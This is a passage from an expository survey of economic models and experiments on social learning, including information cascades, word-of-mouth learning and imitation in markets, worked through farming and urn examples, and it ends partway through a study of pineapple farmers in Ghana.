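Between these two situations there is a point where failures are equally common in both cases, and the valley cannot get past it. Other people's harvests contain no information there, so newcomers act on their initial belief and use half a teaspoon, which pushes the valley back towards where it started. If x₁ is the share who use half a teaspoon when it is enough and x₀ the share who use it when it is not, the failure rates are equal when

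0.1 + 0.1x₁ = 0.1 + 0.2x₀, or x₁ = 2x₀.

As farmers ask more neighbours, the valley ends up closer to this condition. At best, everyone uses half a teaspoon when it is enough, but half of the farmers also use it when it is not. Asking a thousand neighbours does not help, because the harvests become less informative as people learn from them.

Wolitzky calls using half a teaspoon a cost-saving innovation, because it always gives a somewhat worse result for less money. A new seed that may raise yields is an outcome-improving innovation. It doesn't cause the same problem, because good harvests are evidence that the seed works both at the start and once everyone has chosen correctly. If people sample enough others, nearly everyone eventually makes the right choice.

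Small samples widen the gap. In one extreme case, a vaccine always works, and skipping it is almost always harmless if the disease is rare but almost always leads to illness if it is common. When the disease is common, about a quarter of people wrongly skip the vaccine if each sees how five others fared, and about 6 percent do if each sees fifty. In the corresponding extreme case for a new crop such as pineapple, which appears only if somebody plants it, two observations are enough for nearly everyone to choose correctly.

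Wolitzky suggests that this may help explain why cost-saving innovations are scarce, though he allows that there are many other possible explanations. In one review of medical studies that he cites, 72 percent of the comparisons involved innovations that raised both cost and quality, and only 1.6 percent involved ones that lowered both. He also cites research on maize farmers in western Kenya, most of whom used too much fertiliser and could have raised their net income by about a quarter by cutting back from one teaspoon to a half. This fits the model only loosely, since farmers in the model's example use too little. The model's main prediction is that adoption should follow local suitability more closely for outcome-improving innovations than for cost-saving ones, but Wolitzky knew of no data that could test it.

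Publishing test results would not necessarily solve the problem, because it only changes farmers' initial belief. Publishing how many people use half a teaspoon would work better, since that number still depends on whether half a teaspoon is enough. Knowing their neighbours' soil type can also help farmers, because when the method works better on some soils than on others, the failure rates do not become uninformative on all soils at once.

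Learning can still succeed in this model if the first generation is well informed, because failures may then be good news about the innovation from the start. But in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) find that accurate private information can prevent learning when people decide one after another and everyone sees all earlier outcomes. For example, when a parent sees few sick children, the disease may be mild, or it may be dangerous but most children are vaccinated. Parents with poor private information mostly act on the public record, so others can work out whether they vaccinated and learn from the result. If each parent has good private information, nobody can tell who vaccinated, and learning may stop.

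### When the better crop changes

Banerjee and Fudenberg assume that the better option never changes. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2024) let it change occasionally and find that even very rare changes can eliminate most of the benefit of asking others.

In their model, a new farmer sees what n people chose last period and can then pay to check which crop is currently better. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A check costs 0.1 and is right 90 percent of the time. A farmer who asks nobody will check, and gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average.

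A farmer who asks one neighbour also gets 0.8 on average. The neighbour cannot stay right more than 80 percent of the time, because copying would then beat checking and nobody would check. Farmers would stop responding to changes, and their choices would soon be worthless as a guide.

If the state of the world is fixed, the population learns with two informants per farmer, because farmers with a split sample check and everyone else can rely on them. If the state changes and farmers with unanimous samples never check, a rare crop's share is multiplied by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in a period when it is the better crop and by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 when it is the worse one. Each crop is better half of the time in the long run, and the product of the two factors is 0.36, which is less than 1, so the rare crop eventually disappears. One crop takes over for the same reason when the 1995 farmers ask one neighbour.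 Once the rare crop is gone, the valley would grow the same crop whichever was better, and farmers would learn nothing from a unanimous sample.

Farmers with unanimous samples must therefore also be willing to check, so those samples can be right at most 80 percent of the time. The average payoff is again 0.8. When changes are very rare, nearly everyone grows the same crop at almost any moment, but it is the wrong crop about a fifth of the time. After a change, most newcomers still hear only about the old crop and copy it. Once enough people have switched for split samples to become common, the rest follow quickly.

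Larger samples do not necessarily help. Lévy and colleagues show that if checks are accurate and cheap enough and changes are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with the same payoff for any sample size. Their calculations for samples of three show that people can do better than this when checks are less accurate, though they still never learn completely. The calculations also show that when checks are very accurate, a farmer who meets two barley growers and one wheat grower should lean towards wheat. Farmers join a correct consensus faster than they leave an outdated one, so the wheat grower is more likely to have switched early to the better crop than to be late in leaving the worse one.

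The *Supplement to "Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment"* (2024) proves that people who ask at least two others still all reach the better option if it never changes, even when they have to pay for their own information. The cost of checking therefore does not explain why these results differ from the 2004 ones. In a changing world, a planner could avoid the failure by ordering a small fraction of farmers to check even when everybody they met agreed, which would keep the valley on the right crop almost all of the time. Individual farmers do too little of this checking because most of the benefit goes to those who come after them. The problem also disappears if private information is free and occasionally strong enough to outweigh any consensus.

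### Reports that change as they travel

Banerjee and Fudenberg introduce their model with a rumour that a colleague is leaving, which people pass on without saying where they heard it. In the model, however, people accurately report their own choices, so no message passes through a chain. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study messages that do pass through a chain, where each person may drop the message or turn it into its opposite.

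Suppose that each person who passes on a message gets it wrong with probability μ, in either direction. After T steps the message is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2μ)^T.

With μ = 0.1, that is 90 percent after one step, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten. Jackson and colleagues mention a viral meme that changed in about 11 percent of its reposts, so an error rate of this size is plausible for some messages.

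A listener can make up for such errors by hearing from many independent sources, provided she knows the error rates. The number of sources she needs grows exponentially with the number of steps each message travels. If no messages are lost, she needs roughly 90 sources for ten steps and 7,500 for twenty. If each person also drops half of the messages, she needs nearly 90,000 for ten steps.

But no number of sources is enough if she is unsure whether people tend to distort messages in one direction. Suppose that 55.4 percent of the messages reaching a farmer after ten steps favour barley. She would expect this share if barley were better and people made errors 10 percent of the time in both directions. She would expect the same share if wheat were better and people turned wheat messages into barley ones 12.4 percent of the time and barley messages into wheat ones 7.6 percent of the time. After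 twenty steps, error rates of about 10.2 and 9.8 percent would create the same confusion. Jackson and colleagues prove that if a listener has any continuous uncertainty about the ratio of the two error rates, however slight, she learns nothing in the limit as the chains get longer.

People at different distances from the evidence can therefore disagree permanently, even if they are all Bayesian and started with the same beliefs. A farmer who has seen the barley trials can be nearly certain of the answer, while one who has heard about them tenth-hand should hardly change her mind. The second farmer could learn more if she knew how far each message had travelled, because she could estimate the errors from how the mix of messages changes with distance. If people pass on good news more readily than bad, the number of messages is also informative, but it depends on the error rates too, so counting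 messages does not solve the problem.

How much this matters depends on what people talk about. A farmer who asks her neighbours about their own fields hears from people who saw the evidence themselves, so small uncertainties about errors have little effect.

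## Herding when people see choices but not results

In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, newcomers hear how other people's harvests turned out. Twelve years earlier, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) had modeled people who see only what others chose. Both papers independently reached the conclusion that a long line of rational people can all copy a mistake made by the first two or three, even though together they know more than enough to avoid it.

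### Two choices and a coin

Farmers choose between two crops, once each and in a fixed order. One crop is better for everyone, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each farmer has a private signal, such as a soil test, that points to the better crop two times in three. She sees every earlier choice, but not the harvests or anyone else's signal. If her evidence favors neither crop, she tosses a coin.

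Suppose barley is better. The first farmer follows her signal, so everyone can work out what it was. If the second farmer's signal agrees with her choice, he plants the same crop. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses the coin. After two farmers, the possibilities are:

- both plant barley, with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9;
- both plant wheat, with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9;
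- they plant different crops, with probability 2/9.

Two barley choices are 2.5 times as likely if barley is the better crop as if wheat is (5/9 against 2/9). If the third farmer sees them and her own signal favours wheat, the odds on barley halve to 1.25, so she plants barley whichever signal she gets. The fourth farmer therefore learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. Two wheat choices start a cascade on wheat in the same way.

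If the first two farmers plant different crops, their signals must have been opposite. The third farmer is then in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. Cascades on barley and wheat therefore occur in the ratio 5 to 2, so in the long run about 71 percent are right and 29 percent are wrong. For signals that are right with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

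A farmer who ignored everyone else would be right 67 percent of the time, and watching any number of predecessors adds less than five percentage points.

### Why cascades start so early

A cascade starts once the evidence from earlier choices outweighs one person's signal, which takes little evidence. In the example, it starts after 2.6 choices on average, and the chance that no cascade has started after ten choices is about 0.05 percent.

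Less accurate signals make a cascade much less reliable. They hardly delay it, because the crowd's choices more easily outweigh a weak signal.

| Accuracy of each signal | No cascade after two people | Cascade is right in the long run | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 25% | 51.3% | 0.3 points |
| 67% | 22% | 71.4% | 4.8 points |
| 75% | 19% | 80.8% | 5.8 points |
| 90% | 9% | 94.0% | 4.0 points |

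Some cascades are wrong because farmers settle ties by flipping a coin. If they followed their own signals instead, two matching choices would always mean two matching signals, and 80 percent of cascades in the example would be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that slightly overconfident people do follow their own signals in a tie, which helps everyone who chooses after them.

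Banerjee gives a starker example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and everyone initially thinks A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine have signals for B, but the person with the one signal for A goes first and chooses A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she goes by the initial belief and also chooses A, and so does everybody else. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have chosen B and the rest would have followed. Her choice is sensible for her but deprives the 98 people after her of her information, an effect Banerjee calls the herd externality.

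A planner could make a wrong herd less likely by hiding the early choices. Suppose the first 25 farmers have to choose without seeing one another's choices. Each is right 67 percent of the time, slightly less often than in a cascade. But the majority of them is right about 96 percent of the time, and everyone who chooses later can see what the majority chose.

Better-informed leaders can make things worse. If the first farmer's signal is right 68 percent of the time and everyone else's 67, the second farmer always defers to her. The whole valley then copies her and is right 68 percent of the time instead of 71. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which avoids this problem.

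Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options, only one of which pays. Some people have a lead, which may be false, and the rest copy somebody else. If half the people have leads and half the leads are true, there is a one in three chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people choose. If nobody could see anyone else's choice, a quarter of a large population would find it. Copying therefore helps the average person, because a discovery spreads to nearly everyone, but it also makes complete failure possible.

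Herding in these models depends on choices that reveal only part of what people know. If each farmer could vary her acreage of barley in proportion to her confidence in it, others could work out her signal from her fields, and the evidence would keep growing. Banerjee replies that many real choices are limited to a few options, such as machines that come in only a few sizes. Adding one compromise option doesn't necessarily prevent herding. In an example from the survey, large errors do disproportionate harm and signals are right 70 percent of the time. The first person then takes the middle option whatever her signal is, so nobody learns anything from her choice and everyone copies it.

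### How little it takes to break one

A cascade of a million farmers contains no more evidence than the choices that started it. In the example, the odds in favour of barley stay at 2.5 however many farmers join. A contrary private signal halves the odds, so farmers will start using their own signals again if the public odds fall below 2. A public report in favour of wheat will lower them enough if such reports are right more than about 56 percent of the time. The report can therefore be less reliable than one farmer's soil test and still end the cascade, even after millions of farmers have joined.

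Bikhchandani and colleagues focused on this fragility in their 1992 paper. Unlike conformity that comes from punishing dissenters or from the advantages of using what others use, a cascade does not grow stronger as more people conform, so it could explain fashions that last for years and then collapse after minor news.

Repeated public reports eventually lead everyone to the right choice. In the 1992 paper's calculations for signals that are right 75 percent of the time, 81 percent of cascades are correct at the thousandth person without public reports. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten. Further public information can only help once a cascade has begun, but a weak report before anyone has chosen can do harm because it can start a cascade immediately, as a slightly better-informed leader does.

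One proposed example is a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This is weak support for the model because the villagers had grown and eaten the corn, so they were reacting to results that people in the model cannot see.

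### Evidence strong enough to overturn a crowd

The models so far limit how much one signal can change a person's mind. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens without this limit. If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, somebody will occasionally have evidence that outweighs the public odds, however lopsided they are, and this rules out mistaken herds.

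An example using a signal distribution from the survey shows why. Each farmer's soil test gives a score s between 0 and 1, which multiplies the odds in favour of barley by s/(1 − s). Most scores are only mildly informative, but one close to zero is overwhelming evidence for wheat. Suppose earlier choices have pushed the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of barley, although wheat is better. A farmer will now plant wheat only if her score is below 0.01. This happens about 2 percent of the time if wheat is better and 0.01 percent if barley is.

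A farmer who goes against the crowd is therefore 199 times more likely to appear when the crowd is wrong than when it is right. Her choice changes the odds from 99 to 1 for barley to about 2 to 1 for wheat. Such farmers keep appearing as long as the crowd is wrong, so no mistaken consensus can last. If scores could change the odds by a factor of at most 3, no farmer would go against the crowd once the odds passed 3 to 1.

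The dissenter is so persuasive because everyone knows she must have had strong evidence. A single dissenter would be less persuasive if some people chose at random, but Smith and Sørensen (1996), in a draft of the same paper, proved that such noise does not affect what people learn in the long run.

Even when the condition holds, learning can be very slow if strong signals are rare. The 1996 draft concluded that the expected time until a correct herd starts is infinite when correct herds are inevitable and no signal is conclusive. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a later result by Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz that this time can be finite or infinite, depending on how common very strong signals are. They also point out that no data could distinguish signals that are extremely strong but extremely rare from signals whose strength is limited.

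The result also fails if information has even a small cost. Suppose the soil tests that are right two times in three each cost a little. Once the first farmer has bought a test and planted a crop, the second can do no better than copy her, whatever his own test would show, so he doesn't buy one. Nor does anyone else, and the whole valley relies on a single test. With stronger signals, more people may pay at first, but they eventually stop if every signal costs at least some fixed amount.

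Learning can also fail when people want different things. Smith and Sørensen show that a population may settle into "confounded learning", in which people still use their own signals and both options stay in use, but the history of choices no longer helps anyone decide. Suppose a climate that favours barley in the valley favours wheat in the hills. An observer who can't tell valley farmers from hill farmers may see the same mix of crops whatever the climate. Wolitzky's farmers fail to learn for a similar reason when crop failures are equally common in both possible states of the world.

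### When the harvests become visible

Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Taking the road less traveled by*, found that people often converge on poor decisions even when everyone learns the payoffs of all past choices. As with Bala and Goyal's farmers, this happens because people can't see the payoff of an option that nobody tries.

In a simple example adapted from a 2002 working-paper version by Cao and Hirshleifer, every farmer can see every harvest. Wheat always pays 1. Barley pays either 2 on every farm or nothing on any, and farmers start out 45 percent sure that it pays 2. Each farmer also gets a signal about barley that is right two times in three. If the first farmer's signal is good, she plants barley and everyone learns what it pays. If it is bad, she plants wheat. Even a good signal for the second farmer then only cancels her bad one, which leaves him 45 percent sure and expecting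 0.9 from barley, so he plants wheat too, as does every farmer after him. If barley is the better crop, there is a one-in-three chance that no one ever plants it.

Here only a cascade on wheat can be wrong. When harvests also depend on luck, a cascade on either crop can be wrong, but a run of bad harvests can end it. In one of the working paper's examples, barley succeeds 80 percent of the time if it suits the valley and 20 percent if it doesn't. Wheat succeeds 70 percent of the time if it suits the valley and 30 percent if it doesn't. Signals are right 80 percent of the time about barley and 60 percent about wheat.

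Suppose both crops suit the valley. If the first farmer has a misleading signal about barley and then a good wheat harvest, the second plants wheat regardless of his own signals. The cascade ends if the number of failed wheat harvests ever equals the number of good ones, which happens with probability 3/7. Otherwise it lasts forever. Overall, the chance that a permanent wheat cascade starts this way is at least 8 percent.

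When people can see one another's payoffs, they will not keep copying others who plant a crop that fails most years. But they may stay with a crop that does well and never learn that another does better.

Seeing results can even make people worse off on average. In another of Cao and Hirshleifer's examples, barley is worth either nothing or slightly more than 2, with equal probability, and wheat is worth slightly more or slightly less than 1. The first farmer has a bad signal about barley and plants wheat. If the second has a good signal and cannot see her harvest, he thinks barley is slightly better on average and plants it, which reveals his signal to others. But if he sees that wheat is worth slightly more than 1, he plants wheat, and so does everyone after him. Because of a small piece of good news about wheat, farmers stop learning about barley, where much more is at stake. Cao and Hirshleifer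 show that delaying such news until one more person has chosen can improve almost everyone's decisions.

Talking about reasons doesn't fully solve the problem either. If each person also learns the private signal of the person just before her, wrong cascades still form and can last forever, because earlier choices can outweigh two signals almost as easily as one. If people could learn everything their predecessor knows, but only at a small cost, they would eventually stop asking and copy, because the predecessor's choice would be reliable enough that an explanation wasn't worth the cost.

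### Two causes of herding

In a cascade, every farmer knows about both crops and has useful evidence of her own. Learning stops because her choice no longer reveals that evidence to later farmers. In Ellison and Fudenberg's word-of-mouth model, farmers always respond to the harvests they hear about. Under that model's must-see rule, a crop dies out because, once it is rare, most farmers' samples no longer include it.

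As a result, observing more people has opposite effects in the two models. Larger samples keep both crops in use in the word-of-mouth valley. In the cascade model, seeing everyone's choices leads farmers to conform, while farmers who saw nobody's would stay divided, with a third growing the worse crop. Herding can also happen much faster in the cascade model. A misleading signal and an unlucky coin toss can start a wrong cascade within two choices, whereas a crop may take centuries to disappear through word of mouth.

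The remedies differ too. A public report can end a cascade even if nobody grows the other crop, because everyone is free to plant it. The report wouldn't help farmers who follow the word-of-mouth rule, because they compare only the harvests in their samples. They would need demonstration fields to bring the missing crop back into those samples, and even then the crop would last only if it tended to spread when rare. In the pure cascade model, farmers would learn nothing from a field they all knew to be a demonstration, because they couldn't see its harvest.

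Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a small population of Bayesian agents who arrive one at a time and see a random sample of earlier choices. If the first few people happen to choose the same option, every later sample contains only that option, and people may never switch. Banerjee and Fudenberg avoid this by assuming an infinitely large population in which both options start with some users, so a few newcomers always hear about the rarer one.

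## What laboratory experiments show about copying

The models make different assumptions about how people use one another's choices and results. In Ellison and Fudenberg's models, farmers compare recent payoffs and forget old ones. In cascade models, people infer what they can from earlier choices and weigh it correctly against their own signals. It is hard to tell from field data which of these real farmers do, because researchers rarely know what a farmer saw before she chose, but in a laboratory they can control what each participant sees.

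### Copying people who have the same evidence

Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, tested whether people copy others who have no more information than they do. A coin toss selected one of two urns, one with six red balls and four green, the other with four red and six green. Groups of eight people then played 20 rounds. In each round, everyone guessed the urn's main colour and then received one random draw from it. In one condition, with 82 participants, people saw all eight draws from every past round. In another, with 152, they also saw everyone's past guesses. The full record stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember it. One randomly chosen guess earned $20 if it was right and $5 if it was wrong.

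A Bayesian agent would ignore the others' guesses, because they are based on the same balls she has seen. Each red ball multiplies the odds of the red urn by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each green ball divides them by 1.5, so she should guess the colour that has come up more often. She would do equally well in both conditions, guessing correctly 71 percent of the time in the second round and more than 99 percent of the time in the last.

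Real participants did worse than this in both conditions. They were right about 5 percentage points more often when they could see the guesses, although this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.8 points. They relied on the guesses mainly when the count was close. When neither colour led by more than 14 balls, 79 percent of those who saw the guesses picked the leading colour, compared with 73 percent of those who saw only the balls.

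Agranov and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the choices of people who saw both:

probability of guessing red = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.27·S + 0.65·A)).

Here A is +1 if a randomly chosen group member guessed red in the previous round and −1 if that person guessed green. S is the number of red balls minus the number of green balls, divided by the total number of balls raised to the power 0.63. Suppose that after ten rounds the group has seen 48 red balls and 32 green. The odds in favor of the red urn are then about 660 to 1. Under the fitted rule, participants guess red 88 percent of the time after noticing a red guess and 66 percent after noticing a green one. If four in five of the others guessed red, participants guess red 83 percent of the time on average. The version of the rule fitted to people who saw only the balls gives 79 percent.

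Copying helps here because people make mistakes in reading the balls, and most of the group is usually right. It would stop helping if people relied on it too much, because some of them have to look at the balls themselves. Popularity weighting has the same limit.

In other conditions, people saw only their own balls. Accuracy was about 8 points higher when people could also see the others' guesses, and about another 8 points higher when they could see the others' balls instead of their guesses. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when people could see only the others' guesses, but did better when people could see both the balls and the guesses.

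Other experiments have tested how people weigh their own evidence against the crowd's. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Weizsäcker of many cascade experiments, which found that people follow their own signals more often than they should. In a cascade, this error helps everyone who chooses after them. A later study with more data found a smaller bias.

People can also rely too much on others. In a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, four people chose simultaneously in each round, after seeing the choices from earlier rounds. To interpret those choices correctly, they had to account for earlier participants having copied the same predecessors. They rarely did, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

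### Copying the luckiest person

Most of the imitation models assume that people compare payoffs. Offerman and Schotter tested whether people allow for luck when they do. Before making a risky decision, their participants could look at people who had already made the same decision, ranked by how well they had done. Participants could have used this information to work out the best choice, but most looked at the top performers and copied them, who were largely lucky risk-takers.

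A second experiment used the takeover game. In a standard version, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, who knows the value, and 50% more to a buyer, who doesn't. The owner accepts any bid that at least matches the value. If the owner accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth 30 to the owner on average and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15 on average. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. But a buyer can gain at most half her bid, so the top earner in a large group will probably be a high bidder who got lucky, and copying that person makes overbidding worse.

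If the values instead run from 50 to 100, the best bid is 100, which gains 12.5 on average. A buyer who overlooks what the owner's acceptance reveals would bid only about 81, so copying a lucky high bidder improves her decision. Offerman and Schotter found that people copied successful bidders both in a version where copying hurt them and in one where it helped.

*When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (Van Tilburg and Mahadevan, 2019) reports an experiment in which other people's results contained no useful information. Each of 96 participants chose six times between a certain $1.10 and a 50 percent chance of $2. They knew these odds, so they could see that each gamble cost them 10 cents on average. Before choosing, they each saw the choices and winnings of one supposed earlier player. Two of the three possible players had gambled five times out of six, one winning every gamble and the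 other losing every gamble. Participants who saw the winner then gambled 2.6 times on average, and those who saw the loser 1.3 times.

In a second experiment, with 208 participants, some people could choose which player to look at. A third of them chose the winner, 11 percent chose the loser, and the rest chose an average player. Those who looked at the winner gambled 3.2 times, compared with 1.9 times for people who saw nobody. Some of this difference may arise because people who chose to see the winner were already more inclined to gamble. The first experiment avoided this problem by assigning the players at random. The stakes were small in both experiments. Only one or two participants received what they had won in the task, and the extra gambling in the second experiment cost about 13 cents on average.

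### Comparing payoffs and counting heads

A farmer who hears from several people can compare their harvests, count how many grow each crop, or do both. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) studied how people combine these two kinds of information in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*. They first compared several rules in a model where each learner observes three people. One rule is to copy the majority. Another is to choose the option with the best average payoff, as in the 1995 word-of-mouth model. A third is to choose by average payoff but follow the majority if the payoffs are tied.

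Suppose the better crop succeeds three times in four and the worse one once in four. If 20 percent of people grow the better crop, copying the majority cuts its share to 10 percent in the next generation. Comparing payoffs raises it to 38 percent, and the combined rule, which compares payoffs and follows the majority only to break ties, raises it to 36 percent. If 80 percent already grow the better crop, either simple rule raises its share to about 90 percent and the combined rule raises it to 92 percent. The combined rule therefore does slightly worse than comparing payoffs alone while the better crop is rare, and better once it is common. In simulations where successful rules spread over 5,000 generations, one of the two payoff-based rules dominated under most conditions.

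In an experiment by McElreath and colleagues, people chose between two crops with random yields and could learn from the choices and harvests of others in their group. They used each candidate learning rule to calculate the probability of every choice, given what the participant had seen, and compared how well the rules predicted actual choices. A rule that used both average payoffs and the number of people growing each crop best described most participants' choices.

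This evidence counts against the 1995 assumption that people ignore popularity, and it somewhat supports Bikhchandani and colleagues' objection that a farmer would notice a sample split 99 to 1. But the method can rank only the rules that the researchers included.

### Why copying the top earner makes markets competitive

Firms that sell the same product affect one another, unlike the farmers in the crop examples, because a firm that produces more lowers the price for everyone. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that if each firm copies whichever firm earned most in the last period, and firms occasionally try something else by mistake, the market ends up at the competitive output. The price then equals the cost of producing one more unit, as if no firm could influence it.

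The market in a later experiment shows how this happens. Three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own output, each firm produces 30 units.

| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 900 each |
| 36, 30, 30 | 24 | 864 for the larger firm, 720 for the others |
| 36, 36, 36 | 12 | 432 each |
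| 40, 36, 36 | 8 | 320 for the larger firm, 288 for the others |
| 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 each |
| 30, 40, 40 | 10 | 300 for the smaller firm, 400 for the others |

A firm that expands from 30 to 36 units reduces its own profit, but it reduces its rivals' profits more. It now earns the most, so the others copy it and every firm's profit falls. When every firm produces 40 units, they all earn nothing. A firm that cuts back to 30 then earns 300, but its rivals earn 400, so nobody copies it and it soon returns to 40.

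Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, state the general principle. Let w be the competitive output and c(·) the cost of production. If some firms produce w and the others produce a different amount q, they all face the same price P, and

P·w − c(w) > P·q − c(q).

At the competitive price, w is by definition the most profitable output. If q is below w, total output is lower and the price is higher, which widens the advantage of the firms producing w because they sell more. If q is above w, the price is lower, which hurts the firms producing q more because they sell more.

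Ding and colleagues then let firms choose between two rules: copying the top earner, or playing a best response, which means choosing the most profitable output given what the others produced last time. Firms adopt rules that have earned a high average profit. Suppose all three firms in the example have copied one another for nine periods at 40 units and earned nothing. One switches to best response, produces 20, and earns 400. Its rivals earn 800 in that period, but their average over ten periods is only 80, so best response has the higher average and can spread.

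If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about outputs, then in the long run either all firms copy and produce the competitive output, or all use best response and produce the Nash output. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, many other outputs are possible. Vega-Redondo's result therefore depends on firms never reconsidering which rule they use.

### Whom people copy in a market

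Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, used this market to test rival theories of imitation. In Bonn, 162 participants played for 60 periods in populations of nine, which were reshuffled into three markets each period. Participants chose among five actions, labelled a to e, that stood for outputs from 20 to 40, without knowing how actions affected payoffs.

One group saw the actions and payoffs of the rivals in their own market, another saw those of people in the same role in other markets, and a third saw both. Theory predicts that people who copy their rivals end up at 40 units, for the reason Vega-Redondo gave. It predicts that people who copy counterparts in other markets end up at 30, because someone who expands to 36 earns 864 while counterparts who stay at 30 earn 900. These predictions hold for a broad class of copying rules, so whom people observe matters more than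 exactly how they copy.

The table compares actual profits in the last 30 periods with profits in simulations where people have an 80 percent chance of copying the best action they see and otherwise choose at random.

| Whom participants saw | Average profit in simulation | Average profit in experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparts in other markets | 855 | 805 |
| Both | 591 | 691 |
| Rivals in their own market | 205 | 605 |

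The order is as predicted, and the differences are statistically significant. But people who saw only their rivals earned about three times as much as the simulation predicts, so copying moved them towards the competitive outcome much less than the theory implies.

Individual choices help to explain the gap. People copied the best action they had seen or kept their own in 58 percent of cases, compared with the 35 percent expected from random choice. Only about a tenth of participants followed this pattern more than 80 percent of the time. When people chose an action they had just observed, they followed the pattern 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the treatment. But in 27 to 42 percent of choices in each treatment, people broke the must-see rule by choosing an action that nobody they could see had used. This is easy to do when all the options are on a list.

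The experiment also tested Schlag's idea that copying should depend on the size of the payoff difference. Among participants who changed their action after seeing their rivals, each additional 100 points of difference raised the chance of switching to the best action by about 5.5 percentage points. The increase was 2.5 percentage points for those who saw counterparts and 1.6 for those who saw both. People's own payoffs had little separate effect on this choice, as proportional imitation implies. However, payoff differences explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether people copied the best action.

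People also took earlier periods into account. They were less likely to abandon an action that had earned them a large part of their past payoffs, and most said in a questionnaire afterwards that their own past payoffs had influenced them. The assumption that people use only last period's results is therefore too strong, even in a task this simple.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of imitation in another experiment, about 62 percent of choices. It also cites recent work in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what they earned.

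### Long-run predictions and short experiments

These experiments show how people choose from one round to the next better than they show where a population ends up. In theory, Vega-Redondo's result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, and the market then spends some of its time at every outcome where all firms produce the same amount. When Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues later tested this, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. The theory describes a very long run in which mistakes are extremely rare, but laboratory participants make them often.

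People may also change the rules they follow. Ding and colleagues cite longer experiments in which participants did this, so a rule fitted to 60 rounds may not describe later behaviour.

Under the 1995 word-of-mouth model, convergence would be hard to observe directly. If the crops are equally good, farmers ask one neighbour, a tenth of them reconsider each season, and η = 2, a rare crop is bound to decline in the long run. But over 20 seasons its typical share falls by only about 7 percent, while good and bad weather moves it by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Detecting the decline reliably would require more than a hundred separate populations. Each would have to be large, because in a group of nine the smallest possible change in share is 11 percentage points.

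Most experiments let everyone reconsider in every round. Doing the same in the valley would speed up the process, but it could also change the outcome, because with too little inertia the farmers can herd on the worse crop.

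## Evidence from farmers, students and investors

Field studies follow people who make real decisions over months or years, but similar choices do not prove that one person learned from another. If two neighbours both plant barley, one may have copied the other, or they may have the same soil and rain, the same seed merchant, or the same tastes.

*Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) cites a famous study of doctors that had this problem. In 1957 Coleman, Katz and Menzel linked the spread of new antibiotics to the social connections between doctors. In 2001 Van den Bulte and Lilien argued that the apparent contagion disappears after controlling for marketing. Doctors who knew one another may have heard from the same salespeople.

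Knowing who acted first isn't enough to show that one farmer learned from another. Suppose two farmers already know exactly how much fertiliser suits each kind of season. The ground becomes wetter, and the first farmer plants in March, uses more fertiliser and does well. The second plants in June, while the ground is still wet, and also uses more. A researcher who cannot measure soil moisture would think the second farmer had copied the first one's success, although neither farmer learned anything.

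### Pineapple in Ghana

Conley and Udry studied three villages in southern Ghana where farmers were moving from maize and cassava to pineapple for export to Europe. The share of farmers growing pineapple rose from less than 10 percent in 1990 to more than 46 percent in 1997. The growers disagreed about how much fertiliser to use, and the official recommendation was more than ten times what they applied on average.

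Interviewers visited 180 households about every six weeks between 1996 and 1998. They gave each farmer the names of seven others, drawn at random from the survey's participants in the same village, and asked whether the farmer had ever gone to each one for farming advice. Conley and Udry treated two farmers as contacts if either said yes. The median farmer had two contacts. Because some contacts lived far apart and some neighbors did not advise each other, Conley and Udry could separate learning from the effects of shared conditions such as weather.

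A contact's harvest counted as good news if it earned more than the median for nearby plots with similar fertiliser use and timing. A wet season that helped everyone was therefore not news. Conley and Udry then calculated an index for each farmer who was about to plant again. After good news from one contact, it is

M = (contact's fertiliser − farmer's own previous fertiliser) / farmer's experience,

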